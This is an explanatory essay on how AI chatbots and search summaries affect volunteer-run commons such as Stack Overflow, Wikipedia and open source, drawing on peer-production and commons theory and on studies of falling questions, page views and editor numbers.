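# What happens to volunteer-run knowledge commons when AI substitutes for volunteers

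## How volunteer-run commons work

A knowledge commons is a body of knowledge or code that anyone may use and that a community maintains under its own rules. The best known is Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia, which launched in 2001. Other examples are Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008, and open-source software such as the Linux operating system, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Volunteers do most of the writing and checking on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. They also do much of it in open source, where companies pay some of the programmers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI models have answered many of the questions that used to bring people to these projects, and they can now do parts of the volunteers' work too. The effect on a commons depends on which part of the work AI takes over.

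### Peer production

In most organised work, people do what a manager asks or what someone will pay for. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, the legal scholar Benkler (2002) argued that free software had revealed another way of working, commons-based peer production, in which people make something together voluntarily, without an employer or a market coordinating them. They look for something that needs doing, judge for themselves that they can do it, and start.

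Benkler argues that this arrangement is efficient because people know their own skills, interests and free time better than anyone else does, and managers and prices capture that information only crudely. People who pick their own tasks may therefore be better matched to them than employees are. But people also misjudge themselves, and Benkler observed that practically every successful project of this kind has some method of weeding out the contributions of those who do.

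A project suits peer production if it is modular, meaning that people can work on separate pieces at separate times. Most of the pieces must also be small, because most volunteers will give only a little time. Finally, integration, Benkler's term for keeping out incompetent or malicious contributions and combining the rest, must take little effort. Where these conditions hold, the total size of the job matters much less than the number of people who share it. For example, 15,000 people can finish a 30,000-hour job by giving two hours each, which many will do for pleasure, but 300 people would have to give a hundred hours each and would need a stronger reason.

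Projects handle integration in different ways. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, a hierarchy of trusted programmers reviews each change. Readers of the technology news site Slashdot rated one another's comments. In a NASA project, volunteers marked craters on pictures of Mars a few minutes at a time, and software averaged their marks so that individual mistakes cancelled out. Benkler classified Wikipedia as relying on social norms, above all a shared commitment to objectivity. That was fair when the site was less than two years old, but its volunteers have since added an extensive system of patrols, bots and written policy.

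### Rules for a shared resource

The word "commons" comes from farming. The astronomer Williams (2026) recounts in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that English villagers once had rights to graze animals and gather firewood on a local lord's land. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that such sharing ends in ruin because each user gains by taking more. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources that had lasted, and in 1990 she set out what they had in common.

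A table in the journal *Ecology and Society*, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, condenses Ostrom's findings into eight principles. Several of them have close counterparts online:

- The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
- Most of the people whom a rule affects can take part in changing it.
- The monitors are users themselves, or answer at least partly to the users.
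- Penalties for breaking rules grow with the seriousness of the offence.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.
- Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to organise themselves.

Wikipedia fits much of this. Editors patrol one another's changes, administrators can block people who persist in breaking the rules, and on the larger editions an elected arbitration committee rules on the worst disputes. Forte, Larco and Bruckman found in *Decentralization in Wikipedia Governance* that authority on the site was becoming less centralized as the community grew, much as theories of offline commons predict. Some of it moved to WikiProjects, groups of editors who look after a subject such as military history. Wikipedia fits least well on boundaries, because almost anyone may edit it and the community polices what stays in an article far more than who may edit.

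Knowledge also differs from pasture. In *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017) adapted Ostrom's approach to information. They use "knowledge commons" to mean the community's way of governing rather than the articles or the code. They point out that people must create knowledge before they can share it, and that one person's use leaves no less of it for others. But creating it uses up limited resources such as time and money.

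The main danger is therefore that too few people will keep contributing, rather than the overuse Hardin described. A model can learn from an encyclopedia article without wearing it out, although the programs that collect training data do strain the servers. Because use doesn't deplete the work, Benkler concluded that a project can support any number of users who give nothing back, provided that the absolute number of contributors stays high enough. AI makes it less certain that it will.

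### Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and open source compared

| | Wikipedia | Stack Overflow | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contribution | An edit to an article, usually public at once | A question or an answer | A pull request, meaning a proposed change to the code |
| Who checks it | Other editors, after publication, with help from bots | Users, by voting and editing; moderators | The project's maintainers, before the change goes in |
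| What the licence permits | Copying and adapting, even for profit, with credit and under the same licence (CC BY-SA) | The same; the licence version depends on the date of the post | Use, change and redistribution; some licences require changed versions to stay open |
| Operator | The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit | The company Stack Overflow, which the technology investor Prosus owns | Varies: a foundation, a company, or nobody beyond the maintainers |
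| Volunteers' formal power | They write the content rules and choose administrators; their votes on board seats are advisory | They elect moderators and earn privileges through reputation; they have no vote on company decisions | Maintainers decide what goes in; anyone may start a fork |

An operator is the organisation that owns a platform's servers and legal rights. A maintainer is a person who decides which changes enter an open-source project and keeps the project working. A fork is a copy of a commons, made under its open licence, that continues under different management.

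The licences protect contributors' motivation as well as users' freedom. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the GPL too. Benkler saw this as a safeguard against one party taking the common work and excluding the others, a prospect that would make people less willing to contribute. Wikipedia's licence works on a similar principle. The site adopted version 4.0 in 2023 after wide discussion among its volunteers (Creative Commons, *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses*, 2023).

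Volunteers have much less formal power over the operator than over the content. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of Use* disclaims any editorial role for the Foundation, which leaves Wikipedia's text to its editors. The Foundation answers to a board of trustees, which in October 2025 had twelve members, six of them chosen by community vote. But those votes are officially recommendations, as Kolbe, Soni and HaeB (2025) explained in *The election that isn't*, an article in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. The board had removed the reference to community voting from its bylaws in 2020. Five days before the 2025 vote was due to open, it dropped two of the six shortlisted candidates.

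The rules for candidates were still unsettled in the summer of 2026. In July the board proposed that only people with at least two years in a governance role or a senior community post could stand. *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) described the change as shutting out ordinary community members. Two weeks after the proposal, the chair of the responsible committee conceded that it needed more work, according to *Union process progresses, unanswered questions about Littler Mendelson remain* (Kolbe and HaeB, 2026). Volunteers can also resist an operator informally, for example by refusing to work or leaving with a copy of the content, but these tactics depend on the operator needing volunteers.

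### Producing, reviewing and governing

A commons involves three kinds of work. Producing means writing an article, answering a question or coding a feature. Reviewing means checking what others have produced and then accepting, correcting or removing it. Governing means making the rules, enforcing them and settling disputes.

Producing content is the easiest work to share, since a passer-by can fix a date in an article and never return. Even so, a fairly small group of very active editors does a disproportionate share of both the writing and the upkeep on Wikipedia, according to the review of earlier research in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026). These core contributors do an even larger share of the reviewing and governing than of the writing.

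One reason is that a reviewer can't judge an edit without knowing the subject, the sources and the community's customs, which nobody has fully written down. Song and colleagues cite a study in which experienced editors used those customs to evaluate AI-written text, while newcomers had to make the same judgements before they had learned how.

Task size also matters. Adding a sentence takes a minute, but checking it may mean finding a book, and settling a dispute over it may mean reading weeks of argument. This work does not divide into the small tasks that suit casual volunteers. It also grows with the project. Song and colleagues review research that found a rising share of effort on Wikipedia went into discussion, coordination and disputes as the site expanded.

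Communities also restrict the strongest tools to people they trust. English Wikipedia has more than 55 million registered accounts, most of them idle, but only its administrators, who number about 800, can delete pages or block users. Its arbitration committee had 15 members in October 2025. On Stack Overflow, users gain privileges as others vote for their posts. An open-source project may have a single maintainer.

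This concentration limits how much a commons can handle. Review capacity is the number of contributions that qualified volunteers can check properly in a given time. If ten reviewers can each check 20 contributions a week, the project can handle 200. If weekly contributions rise from 150 to 400, half will go unchecked or wait in a queue, unless the new ones are quicker to judge. Governance capacity is a community's ability to make rules, enforce them and settle disputes with the people it has. It is harder to measure but depends on many of the same people.

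### Four kinds of substitution

Substitution means AI doing something that a volunteer or visitor used to do. AI can replace the reader's visit, the asker's question, the contributor's draft or the reviewer's judgement, and the consequences differ considerably depending on which of these it replaces.

Someone who gets a fact from a chatbot may never open the Wikipedia article the fact came from. The article is unharmed, but the project loses a person who might have noticed an error, edited the article or donated. By Benkler's reasoning, losing a reader who would never have done any of these things does no harm, so the damage depends on how many contributors and donors start out as readers.

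A lost question does more immediate harm, at least on Stack Overflow, where the question is itself a contribution. When a programmer asks a chatbot in private instead, nobody writes a public answer, and the next programmer with the same problem finds no record. Wikipedia is less exposed to this loss because its editors don't wait for readers to ask before they write. The research so far fits that difference. Song and colleagues report that studies found a sharp fall in Stack Overflow questions after ChatGPT's release, but mixed effects on Wikipedia's readership and muted effects on its editing.

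AI lets one person produce in minutes a draft that used to take an afternoon, so more drafts arrive while the number of qualified reviewers stays the same. Reviewers used to treat clumsy prose and missing references as quick signs of careless work, but AI-written text can be fluent, tidy and apparently well sourced while being wrong.

AI that takes over reviewing could lift the ceiling itself. Wikipedia has relied on simpler automation for years, and damaging edits lasted far longer when its anti-vandalism bots went offline, according to a study that Song and colleagues cite. But spotting vandalism is a narrow task. Judging an article's neutrality means applying the community's standards, and other work in their review found that models asked to apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy departed from editors' practice in systematic ways. Ostrom's principle about monitors also applies. An editor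 who reviews badly must answer to other editors, whereas a model can be accountable only through the people who choose it, set it up and can switch it off.

These effects can occur together and partly offset each other. A site that receives fewer questions also has fewer to check, so a drop in activity alone does not show that accuracy has declined.

### Measuring the effect of AI

Activity on these sites rises and falls for many reasons, and a drop after ChatGPT's release may have had other causes. Many of the studies therefore use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. Suppose that a programming forum goes from 100 posts a day to 70 after a chatbot appears. Over the same months a comparison forum, on a subject where the chatbot is no help, goes from 100 to 90. The estimated effect is the first change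 minus the second:

(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30 + 10 = −20

The chatbot, on this estimate, cost the programming forum 20 posts a day. The other 10 would have gone anyway.

The calculation assumes that without the chatbot both forums would have moved in parallel. If the programming forum was already on its way down to 80, the chatbot's true effect is a loss of 10, and the estimate is twice as large as it should be. The method can also underestimate the loss. If some users of the comparison forum turned to the chatbot as well, and that forum would otherwise have slipped only to 95, the true loss is 25. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar paths beforehand. Similar paths make the assumption more believable but cannot prove it, because nobody can observe what the programming forum would have done without the chatbot.

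## The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers posted 109,120 questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 969 in September 2026. But the number of questions had been falling for eight years before ChatGPT, and people who know the site well disagree about how much of the decline AI caused.

### The monthly count

The figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the databases of Stack Overflow and its sister sites. Anyone can rerun the search, which is query 1926661. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives these results from data that ran to October 24, 2026:

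| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Before ChatGPT, the monthly count of questions took more than eight years to fall by 47%. It then fell by 84% in about two years, by 77% during 2025 and by another 77% in the first nine months of 2026. It has been roughly level since August. October's count was 808 after 24 days, a pace of about 1,040 for the full month, so the apparent drop of a sixth is only because the month is incomplete.

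Published figures for the same month also differ. For July 2026, the news site PPC Land reported 1,442 questions, the blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* reported 1,346, and the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported 1,304 in *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026). By late October, the same query returned 1,175 for July. The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so a month's total shrinks as deletions accumulate. The table probably understates the fall, because older months have had years of deletions and recent ones only weeks.

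### The first months after ChatGPT

To isolate ChatGPT's effect, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that the chatbot was less likely to affect. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in either country. The other two were mathematics forums, one for university-level questions and one for research, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The team fitted a difference-in-differences equation to weekly counts from January 2022 to May 2023:

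log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release)

The site effect accounts for lasting differences in size between the forums, and the week effect accounts for whatever hit all of them at once, such as a holiday. The remaining difference, β, is estimated at −0.163. Because the equation uses logarithms, that means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%, on average over six months. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and it levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

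Both figures count questions and answers together. For questions alone, the average fall was 10%, and that estimate was less certain. The team regards 25% as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some activity away from the comparison sites too. On Stack Overflow, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in those six months. At the preceding years' rate of decline, that drop would have taken nearly three years.

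Posts about widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript fell the most. Across 69 programming languages and tools, posts tended to fall more for those with more public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code (a correlation of −0.45). People asking ChatGPT instead would produce this pattern, since ChatGPT was trained on that code and worked best for those languages. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards, did not fall, probably because interest in AI was bringing new people to the subject.

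The team also tested whether ChatGPT had replaced only the poor questions. Judging by votes, it had not, since the share of questions with a negative score five weeks after posting stayed flat and the scores of answers hardly changed. Experienced users posted less too. Users with 1 to 10 earlier posts, and those with 11 to 100, posted a little over a fifth less than the comparison predicted, and those with more than 100 posted about 15% less. The fall among first-time posters was only 8%.

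Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, instead compared questions with those from the same months one year earlier. Across the 50 most common tags, the subject labels that askers attach to their questions, they found a marked fall, again largest where ChatGPT had the most material to learn from. They also forecast Stack Overflow's traffic from visits to other popular websites. Actual visits fell about 12% below the forecast, a loss of roughly a million people a day.

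The two teams disagree about newcomers. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of askers' accounts rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer users left first. The disagreement may come partly from the measures, since someone posting for the first time may have opened an account years earlier. The teams also used different comparison groups. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues left the disagreement to later research.

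Programming communities on Reddit, a general discussion site, showed no detectable fall over the same period. Burtch and colleagues attribute this to "social fabric": Reddit's programmers have stronger ties to one another, and a chatbot replaces company less well than it replaces correct answers. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the contrast between the two sites and did not measure social ties. Stack Overflow also accepts only practical questions with answers that others can check, which are the kind a chatbot handles best. The difference in what people post may therefore explain Reddit's stability as much as social ties do.

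Both studies end in the spring of 2023, so their estimates describe only the start of the fall. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness* (2025) cites an even lower early estimate, from 2023, of 2.6%. By May 2024 weekly posts had fallen to 30,000. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their main estimate that far. By then people in Russia and China could use other capable models, and the models had become better at mathematics, so the four sites no longer showed what Stack Overflow would have looked like without AI. Anyone who tries to measure the much larger losses since then faces the same problem.

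### Harder questions, but fewer of them

The questions people still post are less routine than before. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University examined 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. They counted a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before, which usually means the asker is combining tools in an undocumented way. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month. Novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month, replacing roughly one in six of those lost. By the seventh month, novel questions were 40.9% of the total, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

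The findings that the mix of questions became less familiar in 2023 and that voters rated them about as highly as before can both be right, because novelty and votes measure different things. A beginner's question can collect many votes because thousands of people share the problem, while an unusual one may get none because few people understand it. Losing routine questions therefore need not raise the average score. A new combination of tags can also mean only that a company has released a new product. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cautioned that votes capture quality only in part and that the remaining questions might be more challenging.

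Later data show a much bigger change in difficulty. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade 30 Python questions from each day between November 2020 and November 2025, after checking it against 124 questions on which four human graders agreed. Advanced questions rose from 15% of the sample to 53.8%, while basic ones fell from an average of a third before ChatGPT to 6.7% by the end. The loss of easier questions was concentrated in subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered heavily. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises several earlier studies that also found the remaining questions were more complex.

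The size of the change depends on the measure. Han and colleagues also counted the branches and loops in the code that askers paste into their questions. Across 13 languages, this kind of complexity ended up only 4.9% above its earlier trend.

AI displaced easy questions first, which raised the share of difficult ones, but most of the difficult ones have since gone too. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, the 109,120 questions of November 2022 would have included about 16,400 advanced ones, and the 4,166 of December 2025 about 2,200. The number of difficult questions would have fallen by 86% while their share more than tripled. The increase in the number of novel questions that Sharma and Li found has not lasted either. In September 2026 the whole site received fewer questions than the 1,700 extra novel ones it had gained each month in 2023.

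Answers fell along with the questions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compared equal periods before and after ChatGPT's release and found 22% fewer answers. The number of questions with an accepted answer, meaning one the asker marked as solving the problem, fell by 26%. These are raw counts, and the study did not use a comparison site to adjust for the existing decline.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, studied who was still answering during ChatGPT's first year. They divided active users into "producers", who had mostly answered questions in the year before, and "consumers", who had mostly asked them. Producers gave fewer answers after the release, but askers accepted a larger share of them. Consumers asked less and, on average, answered more. Much of that rise occurred because many occasional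 answerers stopped altogether, while those who carried on gave about as many answers as before (2.75 each, against 2.77). Consumers' answers also became more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. The site came to rely more on its established experts, although they were answering less.

### The decline before ChatGPT

Many programmers blame Stack Overflow itself for the decline. Questions peaked in 2014, and *Stack overflow is almost dead*, from the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, connects the start of the decline with moderators closing questions faster. It dates a steeper fall from June 2020. Huxiu reports that nearly half of new users' questions were closed or marked down. People who found this unfriendly could go elsewhere. *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, from the same newsletter, points to video tutorials and to Discord and Telegram groups,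 where asking was more relaxed. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 2023 moderators' strike, reports that volunteers were also losing trust in the company from 2019.

Breunig (2025), in *StackOverflow's LLM-Accelerated Decline*, concludes that chatbots finished off a site that was already failing. The number of questions had halved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which supports the claim that the decline began earlier.

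Strict moderation is a much weaker explanation of the fall after ChatGPT's release. The site's culture had put people off since 2014, so it does not explain why the fall steepened within weeks of the release, and it does not easily explain why the subjects best represented in training data lost the most. Even before ChatGPT, popular subjects attracted more duplicate questions, which moderators close, yet Han and colleagues found no similar shift away from well-covered subjects when they ran the same analysis on 2019–2022. Three of the four comparison sites in the 2024 study belong to the same network as Stack Overflow and use the same voting system, but activity on them did not fall as sharply.

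The two causes probably reinforced each other. A chatbot answers in seconds, and to attract someone whose last question was closed as a duplicate, it only has to be better than that experience. Difference-in-differences estimates ChatGPT's effect on a Stack Overflow with strict moderators, so it cannot show how many questions a friendlier site would have kept. Reddit's programming communities suggest that the number might have been substantial, at least in the first few months.

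How much of the later fall AI caused depends on what would have happened without it. From 2016 to 2022, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 7,000 a year. If questions had continued to decline at that pace, the site would have received roughly 60,000 in September 2026. Han and colleagues assumed a faster decline by projecting forward only the two years before ChatGPT, which include the steeper fall that began in 2020. Even so, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below the projection by November 2025.

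Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that, in the company's annual survey, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The timing fits AI as a cause of the fall in questions, but it also fits almost anything else that grew over those years. The 2023 survey offers slightly better evidence, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could use it to compare individual developers. Among developers of similar age, experience and occupation, those who used ChatGPT were slightly less likely, by 0.8 percentage points, to contribute to Stack Overflow every week. However, people who had already abandoned the site were unlikely to take the survey.

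None of these figures separates the questions people took to chatbots from the further losses this caused. When askers leave, answerers have fewer people to help and a smaller audience to impress. Some stop answering, which gives the remaining askers another reason to leave. AI very probably started the collapse after 2022 and accounts for most of it, directly or through this cycle, but nobody has measured its exact share.

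### The company's reply

On October 29, 2026 the company answered its critics in *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated*, a blog post that Slashdot (2026) quoted at length. Its senior vice-president of community argued that, contrary to the headlines, the way people reach the knowledge has changed but the knowledge has not been lost. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced ones and using the site to check AI answers. AI models are trained partly on the archive, and AI assistants draw on it when they answer. The company also offers a product that organises firms' internal knowledge and a trial version of an exchange for AI agents.

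None of this contradicts the count of new questions. In an earlier argument over traffic graphs, Stack Overflow could object, in *Insights into Stack Overflow's traffic*, that changes in how it measured visits had made the figures misleading. That objection doesn't apply to the question count, which comes from the posts themselves.

The survey is weak evidence that the public site is healthy. Han and colleagues' data suggest that developers may well be asking harder questions, but the site received 969 questions in total in September 2026. The company also recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, at least in 2023, which favours people who still use the site. There may be fewer of those people now. The 2023 survey drew 89,184 responses in 12 days. The 2026 survey drew more than 30,000 in seven weeks, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are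 here!* (2026).

The company has a stronger case about its archive, which holds about 24 million questions and remains useful to people and to models. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told ITPro that "Stack is far from dead", though the same article, *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*, reports that many developers now regard the site mainly as an archive. These views are compatible, because a company can earn money from an archive that has almost stopped growing. At September's pace, the site would gain fewer than 12,000 questions a year, or about one for every 2,000 it already holds.

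Programming knowledge also goes out of date. KIberblick points out that readers of a public page could see when an answer was written and whether a later comment warned that it no longer worked in newer versions. Models can learn about new software from its documentation and code, and they have continued to improve at programming while the number of questions fell. It is still unclear whether those sources can fully replace the missing discussions.

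## Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost readers since ChatGPT's release, but editing has not collapsed the way question-asking on Stack Overflow did. People viewed its pages about 8% less often in the spring and summer of 2025 than a year earlier, and AI summaries in Google's search results explain some of the lost visits. The English edition still has nearly as many regular editors as in 2009. Researchers have found only weak signs that AI reduced editing, and a much larger fall in editor numbers began 15 years before ChatGPT.

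### The fall in page views

Around May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic, mostly from Brazil, that looked human. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the Foundation updated its bot detection and applied it to the data for March to August 2025. Much of the extra traffic in May and June came from bots built to evade detection. Human traffic had not appeared to be falling, but excluding these bots, it was down by about 8%, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Marshall Miller of the Foundation announced the result that October and, in a passage that FlowingData (2025) reproduced, attributed the fall to generative AI and social media, especially to search engines that answer questions themselves.

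The true fall could be smaller or larger than 8%. NDTV mentions reclassified data only for 2025. If the 2024 data was not reclassified and counted some bots as people, the Foundation overstated the fall. Bots that still escape detection would make the fall look smaller than it was.

Page views across all Wikimedia projects fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025, from 194 billion to 177 billion, while the number of internet users rose from 3.3 billion to 6 billion, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of the Foundation's board. Views jumped by 25% in April 2020, early in the pandemic, but were declining again by 2022. Henner also cites an estimate by the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb that visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. The Foundation's own data suggest a much smaller fall, but they count page views, and a single visit can include several.

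The fall in page views varies greatly by subject. In *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, Villa (2026) tracked 5,000 articles in eight languages, drawn from a list of topics that editors consider essential. Between 2016–2019 and the year to March 2026, their combined views fell by 26%. Mathematics, the physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, while biographies and geography lost less than 10% in half of the languages. The ranking of subjects by loss was almost the same in every language.

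Views of these articles fell by 15% in English and by more than half in Spanish and Portuguese. Villa noted that if the loss simply followed the use of AI, which is heavy among English speakers, English would have lost more. In some languages, recently updated articles also lost a smaller share of their views. In English, the tenth of articles with the most recent substantial edits lost about 7% of their views, and the tenth with the oldest lost 34%. Maintenance may attract readers, but editors also update popular articles more often.

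In its April 2026 draft plan for the coming year, the Wikimedia Foundation described the loss of traffic as structural rather than temporary.

### Editor numbers before and after ChatGPT

Wikipedia usually counts a person as an active editor after about five edits in a month. The early figures below come from ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'*, and the latest comes from Wikipedia's statistics page.

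| Month | Active editors on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| March 2007 (the peak) | 54,510 |
| Late 2009 | about 40,000 |
| December 2025 | 37,750 |

The number fell by 27% in less than three years after the peak, and 16 years later it was only about 6% lower still. Part of that 6% may come from a change in definition, because the early figures include people with exactly five edits and the latest counts only those with more than five. The table leaves out any ups and downs between 2009 and 2025.

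GroupLens' *Kids these days* (2012) found that the quality of new users' first edits had not fallen substantially since 2006, contrary to an early theory that Wikipedia had begun to attract worse newcomers. But other editors were rejecting more of the good newcomers' work, and fewer of those newcomers stayed. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, blamed the decline largely on the quality controls Wikipedia had built to cope with its growth. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated several of their tests on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia and found similar patterns. Growing communities can therefore drive newcomers away even without AI.

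Recruitment has continued to weaken. Henner reports that new registrations across the Wikimedia projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, a drop of 36%. That is four times the percentage fall in page views, so a shrinking audience cannot be the only cause. Total edits rose by 37% over the same period, which Henner interprets as fewer volunteers doing more work.

*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) traces editing on English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Since the peak around 2007, monthly edits have fallen by 55% on articles, 68% on the pages that hold policies and group projects, and 78% on the discussions attached to those pages. The busiest 1% of editors now do a larger share of the work on most kinds of page.

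The team also tested whether ChatGPT had changed these trends. Immediately after its release, edits to policy and project pages dropped by 22% relative to article edits, and edits to their discussion pages dropped by 25%, but the longer trends did not change. The unchanged trends are good evidence that AI did not shift the balance between writing and governing. The comparison cannot rule out an effect on editing as a whole, because it used article edits as the baseline and would miss an equal percentage drop in every kind of editing.

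### Articles that ChatGPT can imitate

Another way to look for an effect is to compare subjects on which ChatGPT could and could not stand in for Wikipedia. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, gave article titles to GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, and asked it to write an encyclopedia entry for each. They then used a second OpenAI model to turn each real article and its imitation into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and compared the directions of the two vectors:

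similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the Wikipedia article and b is GPT-3.5's version. A score closer to 1 means the two texts are more alike. The team classed articles above the median score as similar and the others as dissimilar.

They began with the 1,000 most-viewed English articles of each month from July 2015 to November 2023 and kept the 2,206 created since January 2020. They measured views and edits from December 2021 to November 2023, a year on either side of ChatGPT's release. The main comparison covers articles in their first six months and adjusts for article length, creation month and the general trend in activity.

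After the release, similar articles received about 29,000 fewer views a month than expected from the comparison with dissimilar ones, with a standard error of about 6,900. The team repeated the analysis with limits on article age from one month to two years and found a statistically significant loss of views at every limit except one month. Similar articles also received about seven fewer edits a month, but with a standard error of nearly four, this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When the team included articles more than ten months old, the estimated effect on edits was close to zero.

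Similar articles lost views only relative to dissimilar ones. Their views stayed about the same after ChatGPT's release, while views of dissimilar articles rose. Views of the two groups had followed similar trends in the previous year, but major news stories not covered by GPT-3.5's training data could also have increased views of the dissimilar articles.

News matters here because GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. The articles in the main comparison were less than six months old in December 2021 or later, so they were created no earlier than about June 2021, and few, if any, were in the training data. The model could still write about an older subject that had only just gained an article, or predict the usual contents of a page about a sports season. The similarity score may therefore partly reflect how predictable a subject is, and public interest in surprising subjects has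 its own pattern over time.

Studies of Wikipedia as a whole have found less evidence of decline. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Reeves, Yin and Simperl that found no significant drop in overall activity after ChatGPT's launch. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found slightly fewer views in some scientific categories in the second half of 2024, but did not establish that AI was responsible. These results are compatible with a loss among popular new articles, because such articles are a small part of the encyclopedia. The results also mostly concern early chatbots, which could answer fewer questions than current ones and often could not search the web.

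### Search summaries, chatbots and video

Wikipedia loses a page view when a reader gets an answer from a search summary, a chatbot or a video instead, and its statistics look the same in each case. Researchers can separate the causes only where one of them reached some readers before others.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its ordinary search results, did so. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin doing so in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the delay to compare about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles. The average English article went from 4,222 visits a month from search engines before the change to 3,559 after it, and the average German one from 624 to 557. In proportional terms:

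(3,559 ÷ 4,222) ÷ (557 ÷ 624) = 0.843 ÷ 0.892 ≈ 0.945

English Wikipedia articles lost about 5.5% of their visits relative to German ones, and 4.8% in a separate comparison with French. The estimated loss is roughly 100 million visits a month.

A test that treated March 2024 as the date of the change showed no effect, as it should have. But the main result would lose statistical significance if the gap between the English and German editions had widened, for some unrelated reason, by more than about 40% of its largest change before May. For French, the limit is 35%. Google disputes the use of search referrals as the measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

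The effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits from search fell by roughly 13%. The true American figure may be lower, since Google introduced the summaries in other countries later in 2024. But even in the United States, the summaries appeared for only some searches.

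This comparison is the best available way to separate the effect of search summaries from that of chatbots. English, German and French speakers could all use ChatGPT throughout 2024, so its effect largely cancels out unless one group took it up faster. But subtracting the 5% from the Foundation's 8% does not give the chatbots' share, because the two figures measure different things. The Foundation compared 2025 with 2024, when Americans already had the summaries for much of the period, and counted every page view rather than only arrivals from search.

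Nobody has isolated the effect of short video in this way. Henner argues that younger people scroll through fragments instead of searching for articles, and that AI sped up this change but didn't cause it. Phones' share of Wikimedia's traffic rose from 62% in 2016 to 74% in 2025, and people on phones make shorter visits. The slow decline before ChatGPT supports the view that habits were already changing.

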